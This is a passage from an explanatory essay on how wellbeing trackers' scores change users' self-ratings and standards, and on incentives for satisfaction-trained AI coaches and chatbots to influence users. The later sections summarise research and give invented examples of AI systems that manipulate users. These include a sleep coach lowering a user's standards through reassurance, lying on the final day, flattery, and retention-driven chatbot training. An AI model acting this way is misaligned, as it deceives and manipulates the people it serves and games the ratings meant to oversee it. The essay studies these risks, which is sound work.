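A designer could ask for the user's own rating before showing the score. That day's score then couldn't influence the rating, although earlier scores still could. Writing down an answer might also make people surer of it, and people who are sure of their feelings seem to defer less. *I Spent 14 Hours Debugging Just One Assignment* (2025) describes a tool that combines automatic emotion recognition with users' own periodic reports. This shows that the approach is practical, but not that it reduces deference.

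The police study tested something similar. About half the officers also rated their stress every day, and received weekly reports and peer support. This group did no better on 12 of the 15 outcomes, better on one and worse on two. But the officers could look at their scores all day before the questionnaire opened in the late afternoon, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of asking people to rate themselves before they see their scores. Frequent questions may also do harm. Hollis cites a 2012 study in which people with depression who reported their mood daily by text message recorded a decline in mood compared with a control group.

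Another option is to delay the score until evening. In the sleep experiments, a false score in the morning affected how people felt for the rest of the day, so a delay should at least protect the hours before the score appears. The score may still change how people remember the day. In the video experiment, participants heard the false heartbeat only after they had finished speaking, and it still changed how embarrassed they felt as they watched. A delay would also remove any benefit of an immediate warning, such as a reminder to calm down during an argument.

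Showing a range addresses the error in the formula most directly. If the woman's watch displayed "2 to 6" instead of 4, she might realise that the score was no more reliable than her own feeling and settle on 5.5. None of the stress studies above compared a range with a single number. Wearers of the colour-changing shirt knew about its flaws and mostly trusted it anyway, which gives some reason to doubt that a range would help, but a vague signal is not the same as a number with a stated margin of error. A range also can't fix a misleading name, because "stress" would still be the wrong label for a measure of arousal even if the measurement were precise and the range narrow.

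The most direct experimental evidence is about the wording of a reading. Hollis and colleagues found that changing only the label changed how people judged their emotions. A watch could display "heart rate above your usual resting level" and leave the wearer to decide whether she is stressed, excited or climbing the stairs. An app's stated purpose seems to matter less. In her dissertation, Hollis presented a stress tracker and a mood tracker to some people as tools for improvement and to others as tools for self-knowledge, and found no significant difference in wellbeing.

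## Telling a real change in wellbeing from a changed standard

Careful wording can reduce a score's influence, but it doesn't explain why a person's rating has changed. If a woman's sleep rating falls from 7 to 5 after she wears a sleep-tracking watch for a month, her sleep, her belief about it or her standard for good sleep may have changed. Researchers who evaluated workplaces and courses encountered this problem in the 1970s. Medical researchers studied it later, because people who live with an illness often change their idea of a good day.

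### Alpha, beta and gamma change

In 1976, Robert Golembiewski and two other organisational researchers divided changes in people's answers into three kinds. In alpha change, the thing being measured has changed and the person still uses the scale the same way. In beta change, the person uses the scale differently. In gamma change, the person has a different idea of what the question is about.

A man rates his fitness 5 out of 10 before he buys a fitness watch. If he starts walking to work, stops getting out of breath on the stairs and raises his rating to 6, that is alpha change. If his fitness stays the same but he lowers his rating to 4 after the watch shows him the average for his age, that is beta change. If he used to think of fitness as being able to carry his daughter up to bed, but now thinks of it as a low resting heart rate, that is gamma change. His two ratings then measure different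 things, so subtracting one from the other makes little sense.

Sprangers and Schwartz (1999), in *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*, applied similar ideas to patients with chronic or life-threatening diseases. They used the term response shift for a change in what a person's self-rating means, and gave it three possible causes. Recalibration is a change in the person's standard, much the same as beta change. Reconceptualisation is a change in how the person defines what they are rating, much the same as gamma change. To these they added reprioritisation, a change in how much each part of what is being rated matters to the person. For example, someone who cared mostly about waking refreshed may, after a few months with Apple's sleep score, care more about a regular bedtime, which earns points.

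Sprangers and Schwartz saw response shift as part of how patients adapt to illness, so a changed standard isn't necessarily a mistake. A man who can no longer run may learn to enjoy a short walk and sincerely say he had a good day.

Neither scheme has a separate category for a changed belief. *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change* treats alpha change as the difference that remains once a researcher has ruled out beta and gamma change. This works well for pain, because patients are rarely wrong about how much pain they feel, but people are often wrong about how long they slept. If a watch convinces a woman that she sleeps badly, and she keeps the same standard and definition of good sleep, a researcher using this method will record a real decline in her sleep even if her sleep hasn't changed.

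### Asking people to rate the past again

The most common way to detect a changed standard is the then-test. When the person gives her second rating, the researcher also asks her to rate the first period again, as she sees it now. Since she gives both answers on the same day, she should be using the same standard for both. Sébille, Lix and colleagues (2021), in *Critical examination of current response shift methods*, describe the calculation, which can be written so that its two parts add up to the total change:

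real change = rating now − new rating of the past

recalibration = new rating of the past − original rating

Suppose the woman rated her first week 7 at the time, rates her sleep 5 now, and now gives that first week a 5 as well. Her real change is 5 − 5 = 0 and her recalibration is 5 − 7 = −2. The same week now earns two points fewer, so her standard has apparently risen by two points and her sleep hasn't changed. Other answers would lead to other conclusions:

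| New rating of the first week | Real change | Recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −2 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | +1 | −3 |

The then-test depends on how she remembers a week that ended a month ago, and she has seen about thirty scores since then. Suppose she slept well that week but now lies awake worrying about her score. After a month of reading "Low", she may conclude that she has always been a poor sleeper and give the first week a 5, the same score she gives her sleep now. The then-test would show no real change, although her sleep has got worse by two points.

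The test would give the same result if her sleep and her standard had both stayed the same but she had come to believe the watch's ratings of her nights. She would use those ratings to judge the first week too, and the researcher would mistake a changed belief for a changed standard.

Memory can mislead people even if they never see a score. Sébille and colleagues note that people may infer how they felt before from how they feel now and whether they think they are likely to have changed. They may also want to justify their efforts. A man who paid for an expensive sleep-tracking ring and gave up coffee on its advice has a reason to remember his old sleep as worse than it was, which would make his improvement look larger.

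*Measuring change in subjective wellbeing* distinguishes random memory errors from those that mostly go in one direction. Random errors average out in a large enough group, but errors caused by a tracker that mostly shows disappointing scores would not. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change*, a study of older hospital patients, adjusted the then-test for faulty recall, which it says no earlier study had done, and concluded that recall errors probably affect patients' answers. A tracker study could check for such errors by asking people to recall something they had recorded in a diary, such as how often they got up during the first week. If people who saw low scores remember getting up more often than they recorded, their new ratings of that week are suspect too.

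*Detection of response shift in health-related quality of life studies*, a review of 107 articles, found 41 uses of the then-test, of which 32 detected response shift. The high rate may mean that changed standards are very common among patients, but it could also arise because faulty memory can produce a positive result.

### Rating a stranger's night

Anchoring vignettes avoid questions about the past. Participants read about a fictional person and rate her on the scale they use for themselves. A vignette about sleep might say that Maria went to bed at eleven, fell asleep after twenty minutes, woke twice and got up at six. Maria's night is the same each time, so if the woman with the watch rates it 7 in the first week and 5 a month later, she must be judging it differently.

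If her rating of her own sleep also fell from 7 to 5, she rated herself the same as Maria both times, and a higher standard can explain the whole drop. If she still gives Maria a 7, her standard has probably stayed the same, and the drop comes from a change in either her sleep or her belief about it, which vignettes can't distinguish.

Researchers can also use vignettes to correct people's ratings of themselves. In *Bonding, Bridging, and Linking Social Capital and Self-Rated Health among Chinese Adults*, participants rated their own health and the health of two people described in vignettes. The researchers then put each self-rating into one of five categories based on how it compared with the participant's ratings of the vignettes. Two people in equally good health should end up in the same category, even if one judges strictly and calls her health "fair" while the other judges leniently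 and calls hers "very good".

This correction rests on two assumptions. One, called response consistency, is that people judge themselves and the person in the vignette by the same standard. A tracker could easily break it, because the woman has spent a month seeing scores for herself but none for Maria. She may now judge herself more strictly while judging other people as leniently as before. She would still give Maria a 7, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that her standard for herself hadn't changed.

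The other assumption, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands the description in the same way. *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults* tried to make this more likely by describing general matters such as fatigue, pain and enjoyment of life, without naming diseases. In a tracker study, each participant also has to understand the description in the same way before and after getting the watch. "Woke twice" may have sounded unremarkable to her before she had the watch, but may sound harmful now.

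That second reading might really be a change in her priorities. Sébille and colleagues classify a changed vignette rating as a sign of reprioritisation, not recalibration. A researcher could try to tell the two apart with two vignettes, one describing a short, unbroken night and the other a long night with several interruptions. If the woman lowers both ratings by two points, she has probably become stricter in general. If she lowers only the rating for the interrupted night, she probably now cares more about interruptions.

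For *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, Topp, Heesen and colleagues (2020) interviewed 100 patients with multiple sclerosis or psoriasis twice to explore whether vignettes could measure response shift. Vignettes are harder to interpret when they describe an illness the rater has never had. Sleep trackers would be easier in this respect, since nearly everyone has had both good and bad nights.

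### One answer that moves alone

Some researchers look for response shift in the answers to ordinary questionnaires, without adding questions. They use structural equation models, which treat several answers as signs of one underlying state that can't be observed directly. Suppose people answer five questions about their sleep, and a month later the average answers to four are unchanged but average satisfaction with sleep length has dropped by two points. If their sleep had got worse overall, the other answers should have dropped too, so researchers using the model attribute the fall to a changed standard for that question.

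Sébille and colleagues give an example of how this can go wrong. Patients might report less acute pain while their general level of pain stays the same. They may have got used to acute pain, which would be response shift, or they may have taken a painkiller that works only on acute pain. Earplugs could similarly affect the sleep questionnaire by reducing awakenings and little else.

The method also assumes that a changed standard affects only a minority of the answers. This is unlikely to hold for a tracker that gives people one score for the whole night. If the score makes them stricter about everything, all five answers will fall together, and the model will count this as a real decline in their sleep.

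Like the then-test and vignettes, these models work best when most people's standards move in the same direction. Suppose half of a tracker's users see high scores and become two points more lenient, while the other half see low scores and become two points stricter. The average recalibration is zero, although every user's standard has changed. Researchers could detect these changes by analysing the two halves separately.

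Researchers could also ask people directly. Sébille and colleagues list interview questions such as whether "a 'good' day" now means something different and whether some things have become more or less important. In another method, people name the five areas of life that matter most to their quality of life and divide 100 points among them. If a tracker user gave sleep 20 points in January and 45 in June, her priorities have probably shifted. But because the total is fixed, the other areas lose 25 points even if she cares about them as much as ever. People can also only report changes they have noticed.

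### Hiding the scores from half the users

The most useful addition to studies of trackers is a control group that wears the same device with its scores hidden. If researchers assign people to the two groups at random, any difference in their ratings beyond chance comes from seeing the scores. This comparison alone doesn't show whether the scores changed people's sleep, beliefs or standards, but researchers can combine it with a vignette and a separate recording of sleep.

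In an example with invented numbers, both groups start by rating their own sleep and Maria's night at an average of 7. For a month, everyone wears a headband that records brain activity, and nobody sees the recordings.

| Average after a month | Scores hidden | Scores visible | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of own sleep | 6.5 | 5.0 | −1.5 |
| Rating of Maria's night | 7.0 | 6.0 | −1.0 |
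| Hours of sleep recorded | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0 |

The hidden group's ratings fell by half a point for reasons unrelated to the scores, perhaps hot weather. Seeing the scores lowered people's ratings of their own sleep by a further 1.5 points. Their ratings of Maria's night suggest that a higher standard accounts for 1.0 of those points. The headbands recorded no difference in sleep, so a gloomier belief probably explains the remaining 0.5. In the equation from the beginning, −1.5 = ΔS + ΔB − ΔC, ΔS is therefore about 0, ΔB is −0.5 and ΔC is 1.0.

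The result depends on whether the vignette ratings reflect the standard people apply to themselves, and whether the headband measures what makes sleep good or bad. Participants also need to be new to tracking, because hiding the scores from experienced users doesn't remove the standard they have already learned.

Spina and colleagues' insomnia trial, in which the control group couldn't see its Fitbit data, had most of these parts. If the researchers had also asked everyone to rate the same description of a night's sleep before and after the trial, they could have tested whether the people who saw their data had become less bothered by the same sleep. No trial of a sleep tracker appears to have done this.

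A changed standard can't directly affect outcomes that don't depend on opinion, such as reaction times, sick days or brain recordings. One statistical method that Sébille and colleagues review uses such measures to look for people whose ratings don't change in line with their clinical condition. It assumes that the clinical measure contains no error, which would be a poor assumption for a sleep tracker. Objective measures are also narrower than wellbeing. If a woman says she is exhausted but her reactions are as quick as ever, she may now count milder tiredness as exhaustion, or she may be exhausted in a way that a reaction test doesn't detect.

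Sébille and colleagues conclude that no single method is best. *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods*, a follow-up from the same group, warns against taking any method's results at face value and adds more alternative explanations for each method's results. For a company that wants to know what its score does to users, a hidden-score group is probably the best place to start, because it at least identifies how much of the change the score caused.

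### When the score becomes the goal

So far, the woman with the watch has wanted good sleep and used the score to judge whether she was getting it. After enough mornings, she might want the score itself. C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah, calls this kind of change value capture. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still developing. She encounters a simplified version of them in her surroundings, often a number, and lets it dominate her decisions without adapting it to her own life.

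In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a relative's long European holiday with two friends. The friends wouldn't go to the opera with her because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily goals. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. Their Fitbits gave them a clear number for steps but not for an evening with a friend.

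Nguyen doesn't object to every use of a tracker. A person who wants to feel less stiff and clumsy can aim for a step count because it is easy to follow from day to day. After a few months, she asks whether she is happier and moves more easily, and she drops the goal if the answer is no. Nguyen counts this as controlled use of a proxy, whereas in value capture she no longer asks whether the goal is helping. He says he has heard many people describe putting on a Fitbit for their health or happiness and realising years later that they had forgotten that larger goal.

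In what Nguyen calls application capture, a person describes her values as she always did but uses a metric whenever she has to apply them. A woman might say that she wants to feel rested, and mean it, yet decide each morning whether she slept well by checking the sleep score on her watch. This would be hard to detect by asking her what good sleep means to her or having her divide up 100 points, because her answers wouldn't change. It might work better to have her compare two vignettes, one about someone who wakes refreshed and sees a score of 58, and the other about someone who wakes groggy and sees a 90. If she prefers the first night as a new user but the second a year later, she has probably started to judge sleep by the score.

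Value capture differs from the usual examples of Goodhart's law, in which people chase a number while still wanting something else and can notice that they aren't getting it. A captured user is satisfied when her score is high, so she doesn't feel that anything is missing.

### Why Nguyen thinks it does harm

Nguyen's main argument is that values work better when they fit the person who holds them. He borrows the philosopher Elijah Millgram's idea that people learn what to value by trying. They adopt a goal, live with it for a while, and notice whether they feel engaged or bored. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard difficulty scale, as most beginners do, and was miserable. He switched to looking for elegant climbs and doing them with as much control as he could, and began to come home happy. His book *The Score*, published in January 2026, opens with a similar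 story about his career, according to the 99% Invisible podcast episode of the same name. He had spent ten years chasing the rankings other philosophers cared about, and was so bored that he nearly quit before he went back to following his curiosity.

A mass-produced metric can't adapt in this way, because it has to mean the same thing for everyone. Nguyen illustrates this with old units of land. A hide was the area needed to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in a desert, and only local people could judge it. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can easily count acres, but the count is less informative about what the land is worth to a family. Steps are like acres, in that a watch counts 5,000 steps on a treadmill the same as 5,000 steps on a mountain path with a friend.

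In *Objectivity Laundering*, an excerpt from the book, Nguyen adds that numbers can hide a choice somebody made. Whether a knee is healthy depends partly on what its owner wants to do with it. A sprinter might accept pain in old age for a chance at a medal, while someone else might care most about walking without pain at eighty. A single measure of health has to favour some of these wishes over others, but the result looks like a plain fact. Nguyen thinks large-scale measurement works best for things that are stable across settings, that people can count mechanically, and that don't involve value judgements. Minutes of sleep come fairly close to meeting these conditions, but a sleep score does not, because someone has to choose its weights.

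Nguyen treats whether value capture exists as an empirical question and considers it well documented, but his best evidence is about law schools. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied online discussions among prospective students. After a magazine began ranking the schools, most students seemed to assume they should attend the highest-ranked one that would take them, whereas earlier applicants had often thought about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. For fitness trackers, Nguyen offers anecdotes. Etkin's finding that a visible step count makes walking less enjoyable fits his account, but the experiments didn't test whether anyone came to care more about steps than about friends.

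### What a captured user might answer

One objection is that people get most of their values from parents, teachers and friends, and few invent their own idea of health. Nguyen agrees, but he objects to values that people adopt unchanged, whatever their source. A friend taught him to love jazz, for example, and he then developed tastes that differed from hers. Trackers are less rigid than law school rankings, since a user can usually set her own step goal or ignore the bedtime part of her sleep score. But she can't change the formula. Part of the score's appeal is that she can compare it with other people's, and she couldn't do that if she changed how it was calculated.

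People also buy trackers because they know they won't exercise without one. A clear daily target helps them do what they have already decided to do, so it could increase their control over their lives. Nguyen grants this and says that value capture is sometimes worth its drawbacks. An unsigned essay, *Is “Value Capture” a Convincing Objection to Gamification?*, goes further. It argues that a Fitbit owner did reflect on her values when she decided to buy the device, like someone who decides once to eat the same breakfast every day. According to the essay, this is harmless as long as she adopted the metric willingly and checks from time to time that her reasons still hold.

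By Nguyen's definition, someone who does those checks hasn't been captured. So the two sides disagree more about how many people do the checks than about what is harmful, and nobody seems to have counted. The essay concedes that people may be too lazy to reflect when they have a ready-made number. The Business Times' *They tracked fitness, food and sleep obsessively. Now, they’re tuning out* (2026) reports on "reformed optimisers" who reconsidered and gave up their wellness metrics, though a newspaper feature can't show how common they are.

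The essay also suggests that the problem may be maximising anything at all, however well the metric fits. John and Shelley might have been just as tiresome if they had insisted on seeing every opera in Europe. This suggestion seems right about their holiday, but it doesn't explain Nguyen's misery on the climbing wall, which ended when he changed his goal.

Users who have thought about their new standard and prefer it are a harder case for Nguyen. A man might buy a fitness watch to lose weight, lose none, and discover after a year that he loves long walks and thinks his old life was lazy. Nguyen answers the argument from consent by saying that agreeing to a value doesn't make it fit. But this man has also lived with the new standard and found that his life goes better, which is the test Nguyen takes from Millgram.

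But the test relies on John's own sense of how things are going, and the experiments with false feedback suggest that a device can alter that sense. He might call the holiday a great success because he reached his goal every day.

A month without scores would make the check more independent. A woman who had worn a sleep tracker for a year could notice how she feels in the morning with no number to consult, then decide whether to turn the scores back on. The year of tracking might still influence her, and she might miss the scores out of habit. But if she felt just as rested without them and still wanted them back, she would at least know that she wanted them for some reason other than better sleep.

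## Why a system rewarded for satisfaction can gain by changing the user

A sleep tracker applies the same formula every night, whatever its owner thinks of the result. An AI coach could vary what it tells her, and if its developers trained it on her ratings, it might learn to say whatever raises them. Her ratings would then be a satisfaction signal, meaning any user rating, survey answer or approval click that developers use to train or select a system.

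The experiments with wearables make part of this plausible, because they show that feedback can move people's judgments of themselves. They don't show a system learning to move them. Researchers fixed the false scores in advance, and no device adjusted them to get better ratings. For a system to learn this, three things have to be true:

- The reward depends on how the user currently judges things.
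- The system's actions affect how she judges them.
- Training, or the developers' choice between versions, can pick up the resulting gain.

The wearable evidence mainly supports the claim that actions can affect judgment. False bad news often had clearer effects than false good news, but a system trained for satisfaction has to push ratings up. Teaching people to judge themselves more leniently, as in the training to count housework as exercise, worked better than false good news. If a coach does learn to influence its users, lowering their standards may work better than inflating their scores.

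### A model in which the user can change

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximize its reward, a number that a reward function assigns to each outcome. Designers usually assume that this function stays fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, the user has a "cognitive state", written θ, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates an outcome, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

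For a sleep coach, the user's actual sleep is part of the outside world, while her beliefs about it and her standard for it are both part of θ. The model therefore separates ΔS in the earlier equation from ΔB and ΔC, but doesn't separate ΔB from ΔC. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether a changed belief should count as a changed reward function.

Once θ can change, a designer who wants to satisfy the user has to decide which version of her to satisfy. Let x_t be what happens at step t, and let R(x_t; θ) be the reward that a user in state θ would give it. The system adds up rewards over H steps, numbered from 0 to H − 1, and H is its horizon. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including these three:

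real-time reward = Σ R(x_t; θ_t)

initial reward = Σ R(x_t; θ_0)

final reward = Σ R(x_t; θ_H)

Real-time reward scores each step by the user's preferences at that moment. Initial reward scores every step by the preferences she had at the start, even after they have changed. Final reward scores every step, including those that changed her preferences, by the preferences she has at the end. A recommender system trained by reinforcement learning on clicks comes closest to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants when she makes it.

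The researchers' main example is a man called Bob. At each step, a system can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob values being left alone at 10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values seeing more at 100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his natural state.

Under real-time reward, influencing Bob gives a reward of −100 at the first step and 100 at every later step. Over two steps the total is 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone. Over three steps it is 100, compared with 30, so influencing him gives more total reward from the third step on. Under initial reward it never does, because the original Bob objects every time. Under final reward it does even with a single step, because Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he judges it.

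Bob's case contains an influence incentive, meaning that a system scores best by changing how the user evaluates things. Carroll and colleagues define this broadly: the incentive exists if every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that scores best makes the user judge things differently than they would if the system did nothing. The change may be a side effect, so the system needn't represent it as a goal or model the user's standards.

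### Ten days with a sleep coach

Carroll and colleagues also imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. It has learned that soothing people's worries about their health satisfies them more than urging them to eat well, so it soothes Alice. She ends up eating badly but sincerely satisfied.

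An invented example shows how this can happen with ordinary ratings. A woman uses a sleep coach for ten days and rates each day out of 10. If the coach is honest and suggests, for example, that she stop drinking coffee in the evening, she gives each day a 6. If it instead keeps assuring her that nights like hers are perfectly good, she gives the first day a 5, because she had hoped for help. By the second day the reassurance has lowered her standard, and she gives each remaining day an 8.

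| Objective | Honest coaching | Reassurance | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | 60 | 50 | Honest coaching |
| Real-time reward | 60 | 77 | Reassurance |
| Final reward | 60 | 80 | Reassurance |

The real-time total for reassurance is 5 + 9 × 8 = 77. All ten days of reassurance are worth 5 each by her original standard, for a total of 50, and 8 each by her final standard, for a total of 80. Honest coaching earns 60 under all three objectives because it doesn't change her standard. Reassurance doesn't improve her sleep, so the rise from 5 to 8 comes entirely from a lower standard (ΔC = −3).

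The two totals for final reward are based on different standards. The woman gives reassurance 80 after being reassured, but gives honest coaching 60 after being coached honestly. Suppose the lower standard adds 3 points to her score for any kind of day. After reassurance, she would then give honest coaching 9 a day, or 90 in total. She would prefer honest coaching both before and after the change, but the objective uses only her score for the option she received.

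Carroll and colleagues construct a similar case for real-time reward. In one state, a user gives the system 5 for leaving her alone and 0 for influencing her. In a second state, she gives 25 and 20. She prefers to be left alone in both states, but influencing her earns more in total because it keeps her in the second state, where she gives higher numbers for everything. Adding up the numbers assumes that a point means the same in both states, which isn't true under beta change, when a person starts to use the scale differently.

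A coach could also combine influence with help. If one day of reassurance permanently lowered the woman's standard, the coach could then give honest advice for nine days at 9 points each and score 86 in total, more than either policy in the table. By her original standard, those ten days would be worth 59, one point less than honest coaching throughout. She would get nearly all the help she wanted, but her ratings would greatly overstate how much the coaching had helped her.

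Developers already build coaches with related rewards. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) describes a chatbot whose reward is a weighted sum of terms for the user, the chatbot's software tools and engagement, with weights that differ between users. At least the engagement term depends on how people respond to the coach, and a person might engage more with a coach that reassures her.

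### How far ahead the system looks

If the sleep coach counts only one day, honest coaching scores higher than reassurance, 6 to 5, but over two days reassurance leads 13 to 12. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a simple class of cases. The user has two possible states, one action moves her from the first to the second, she can never go back, and nothing happens by chance. Suppose some policy earns a higher long-run average reward per step after the change than any policy can earn without it. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises real-time reward will change her.

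The proof works because the loss from reaching the second state is limited, while the gain recurs at every step. If influence loses c points once and gains g points per step, its total advantage over H steps is roughly gH − c, which is positive when H exceeds c/g. For the sleep coach, g is 2 and c is 3, so the advantage after ten days is 17 points. If the reassurance annoyed the woman so much at first that it lost 30 points, the coach would still come out ahead from the sixteenth day.

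The theorem is about which policy is best, and training may not find that policy. It also covers only permanent changes, so it doesn't apply to Bob, who recovers when left alone. Influencing him still increases the system's reward, because the system can keep showing him conspiracy theories.

The benefits of influence may also fade. In another of the paper's examples, influencing the user yields a reward of −10 on each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, while leaving her alone yields 1 a step. Influence is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. Reassurance about sleep might follow this pattern if users gradually noticed that they were still tired.

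Optimizing over a longer period can remove some incentives, such as a recommender system's incentive to show clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click today, but the reader becomes disillusioned and values later recommendations less. The system therefore shows clickbait if it optimizes only one step ahead, but ordinary news if it optimizes further ahead.

The sleep coach could face the same choice after the woman has a bad night, if it can either tell her the truth or say she slept wonderfully. Suppose she rates each honest day 6. If the coach lies, she gives that day an 8, then realises she can't trust it and rates every later day 3. Lying gets a higher total rating than honesty over one day (8 against 6) but a lower one over two (11 against 12). If the coaching ends after ten days, the coach gets the highest total, 62, by being honest for nine days and lying on the last, when there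 are no later ratings to lower. Carroll and colleagues find the same pattern in their clickbait example when the interaction has a fixed end. If the system instead always plans at least two steps ahead of its current step, it never shows clickbait.

Carroll and colleagues say YouTube explored longer horizons partly because of clickbait. They warn that a longer horizon can also make other kinds of influence possible. A system can't learn a strategy that takes a hundred steps if its training counts rewards only ten steps ahead, and getting someone into an addictive habit takes time. Lengthening the horizon to remove the incentive for clickbait could therefore create an incentive for habit formation. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence users.

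A longer horizon helps only if the harm from influencing the user eventually lowers the reward. The clickbait reader notices that the headlines misled him and later behaves differently, but the woman with the lower standard may notice nothing wrong. Like Nguyen's captured tracker user, she is satisfied by the standard she now has, so a longer horizon only adds more days on which she gives an 8.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes capping how far a system may shift a person's preferences, both at any one step and in total. With a total cap of one point, the system in the ten-day example would no longer gain by replacing honest coaching with reassurance, since the woman's rating could never rise above 6. But a developer would have to measure the shift to enforce the cap, and it is easy to mistake one kind of change for another when using methods such as vignettes and the then-test.

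### Incentives that training can miss

The idea is older than Carroll and colleagues' model. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that social media algorithms designed to maximise clicks do best if they "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". A forum post, *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, quotes the passage, calls the claim bold and surprising, and asks what evidence supports it. The question is reasonable, because an algorithm may not discover a strategy even if it would increase clicks.

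Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed, hidden and pursued. An incentive is present if a behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is revealed if the system would tend to learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and hidden if it would not. The system pursues the incentive only if it behaves that way. When a reward depends on the user's current judgment and the system can affect that judgment, an incentive to influence the user may well be present, but whether it is revealed depends on the training.

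Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which an agent either cooperates or defects at each step. Defecting earns an extra half point immediately, but cooperating raises the next step's reward by a full point. The researchers trained agents on immediate reward alone, so the agents should have learned to defect, and with ordinary training they almost always did.

The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many agents at once and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of agents from the best 20%. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although the reward had not changed. Cooperating made an agent's later steps more rewarding, so agents that happened to cooperate ranked higher when the outer loop compared them.

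The same outer loop had a similar effect in a simulated news service. Showing a topic made simulated users more interested in it, and users who disliked the top article used the service less. Over 20 runs, the outer loop made the recommender's predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, which suggests that weaker ones couldn't learn to benefit from changing users' interests. Krueger and colleagues built these users to be easy to influence, so the experiment shows that a training method can reveal an incentive, but it doesn't measure how much real readers change.

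A company that tests several versions of a sleep coach and keeps the one with the best ratings is running an outer loop by hand. Even if the company trains each version to optimise only its next reply, comparing their ratings after a month will favour a version whose early messages happened to lower users' standards. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this kind of selection by rotating agents between environments, so that no agent benefited from its own earlier influence. The rotation worked in the game but not in the news simulation.

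### Training without a long relationship

However, developers don't train most chatbots over months with one user. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate individual replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot trains on those predictions. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) says current methods still rely heavily on these short-term signals, and *Long-term Measurements* (2026) criticizes them for ignoring how preferences deteriorate over time. If training never records what a reply does to a user's standards a month later, it can't directly reward the chatbot for lowering them.

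This is a good reason to doubt that an ordinary chatbot has learned a slow strategy like the one in the ten-day example, but it doesn't rule out quicker influence. A rater reads the whole reply before judging it, so the reply can affect its own rating. Carroll and colleagues point out that the standard method resembles final reward if each word or word fragment counts as a step, but is short-sighted if each whole reply counts as one. Either way, a chatbot can gain from flattery, an authoritative tone or leaving out awkward information.

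Rewarding short-term satisfaction may also favour features that users later regret. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) warns that developers usually collect preferences in single interactions, when an AI that seeks a relationship with the user is most appealing.

Developers can also train a chatbot to improve long-term outcomes without following any one person through training. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a company releases a chatbot, records many conversations and notes how each one ended, for example with a purchase. The company trains a model to predict that outcome from the conversation so far and a possible next reply. It then trains the chatbot, one reply at a time, to produce replies with better predicted outcomes, releases the new version and repeats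 the cycle. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the predictions are accurate and each round improves the individual replies, the expected outcome of whole conversations will not get worse.

The method did better than training on single replies in six negotiation games between language models. Those games provide no evidence about users' standards, but a company could use a satisfaction survey instead of a purchase as the outcome. The prediction model would learn from many people at different stages, so no single user would have to stay for months. If early reassurance led to higher ratings at the end, the model could learn to score reassuring replies highly. Carroll and colleagues make a similar argument about recommender systems. If a system picks each item for its predicted effect on a long-term measure and its developers keep retraining it, it can approach the best long-horizon policy even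 though it seems to choose one item at a time.

In practice, distant outcomes are hard to learn from. *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (2026) describes a trade-off in training a chatbot to improve a simulated user's mental state. Rewarding the change after one reply makes it clear which reply deserves the credit but misses delayed effects. Rewarding a change many replies later captures those effects but mixes them with the effects of everything the chatbot said in between.

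Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, encountered this problem with Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI. They trained a model to predict 39 measures of user behaviour, such as whether a user would agree with the chatbot, gain an insight or return within a few days, and used its predictions to choose between replies in simulated conversations. Choosing replies only by the predicted chance that the user would return raised predicted retention by 0.78 percentage points. Using a mix of 26 measures raised it by 1.54 points, because frequent signals such as appreciation distinguished between replies much better than a return days later.

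Choosing replies only to make users agree raised predicted retention by 1.47 points, almost as much as the mix. Simulated users also showed less distress, but they wrote shorter messages and had fewer insights. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop in distress to users revealing less, not to better welfare. The company gave real users a chatbot trained on the mix instead, and the share who returned after a week rose by 2.6 points.

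The weak signal from distant outcomes is therefore only a partial obstacle, because a company can reward frequent behaviours that predict the outcome it wants. Some of those behaviours may be easier to produce by pleasing users than by helping them. Neither the simulations nor the live test measured whether users' standards changed. *Position* (2026) adds that retention goals and usage-based pricing give companies a commercial reason to keep users satisfied in the short term.

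### When influence is weak

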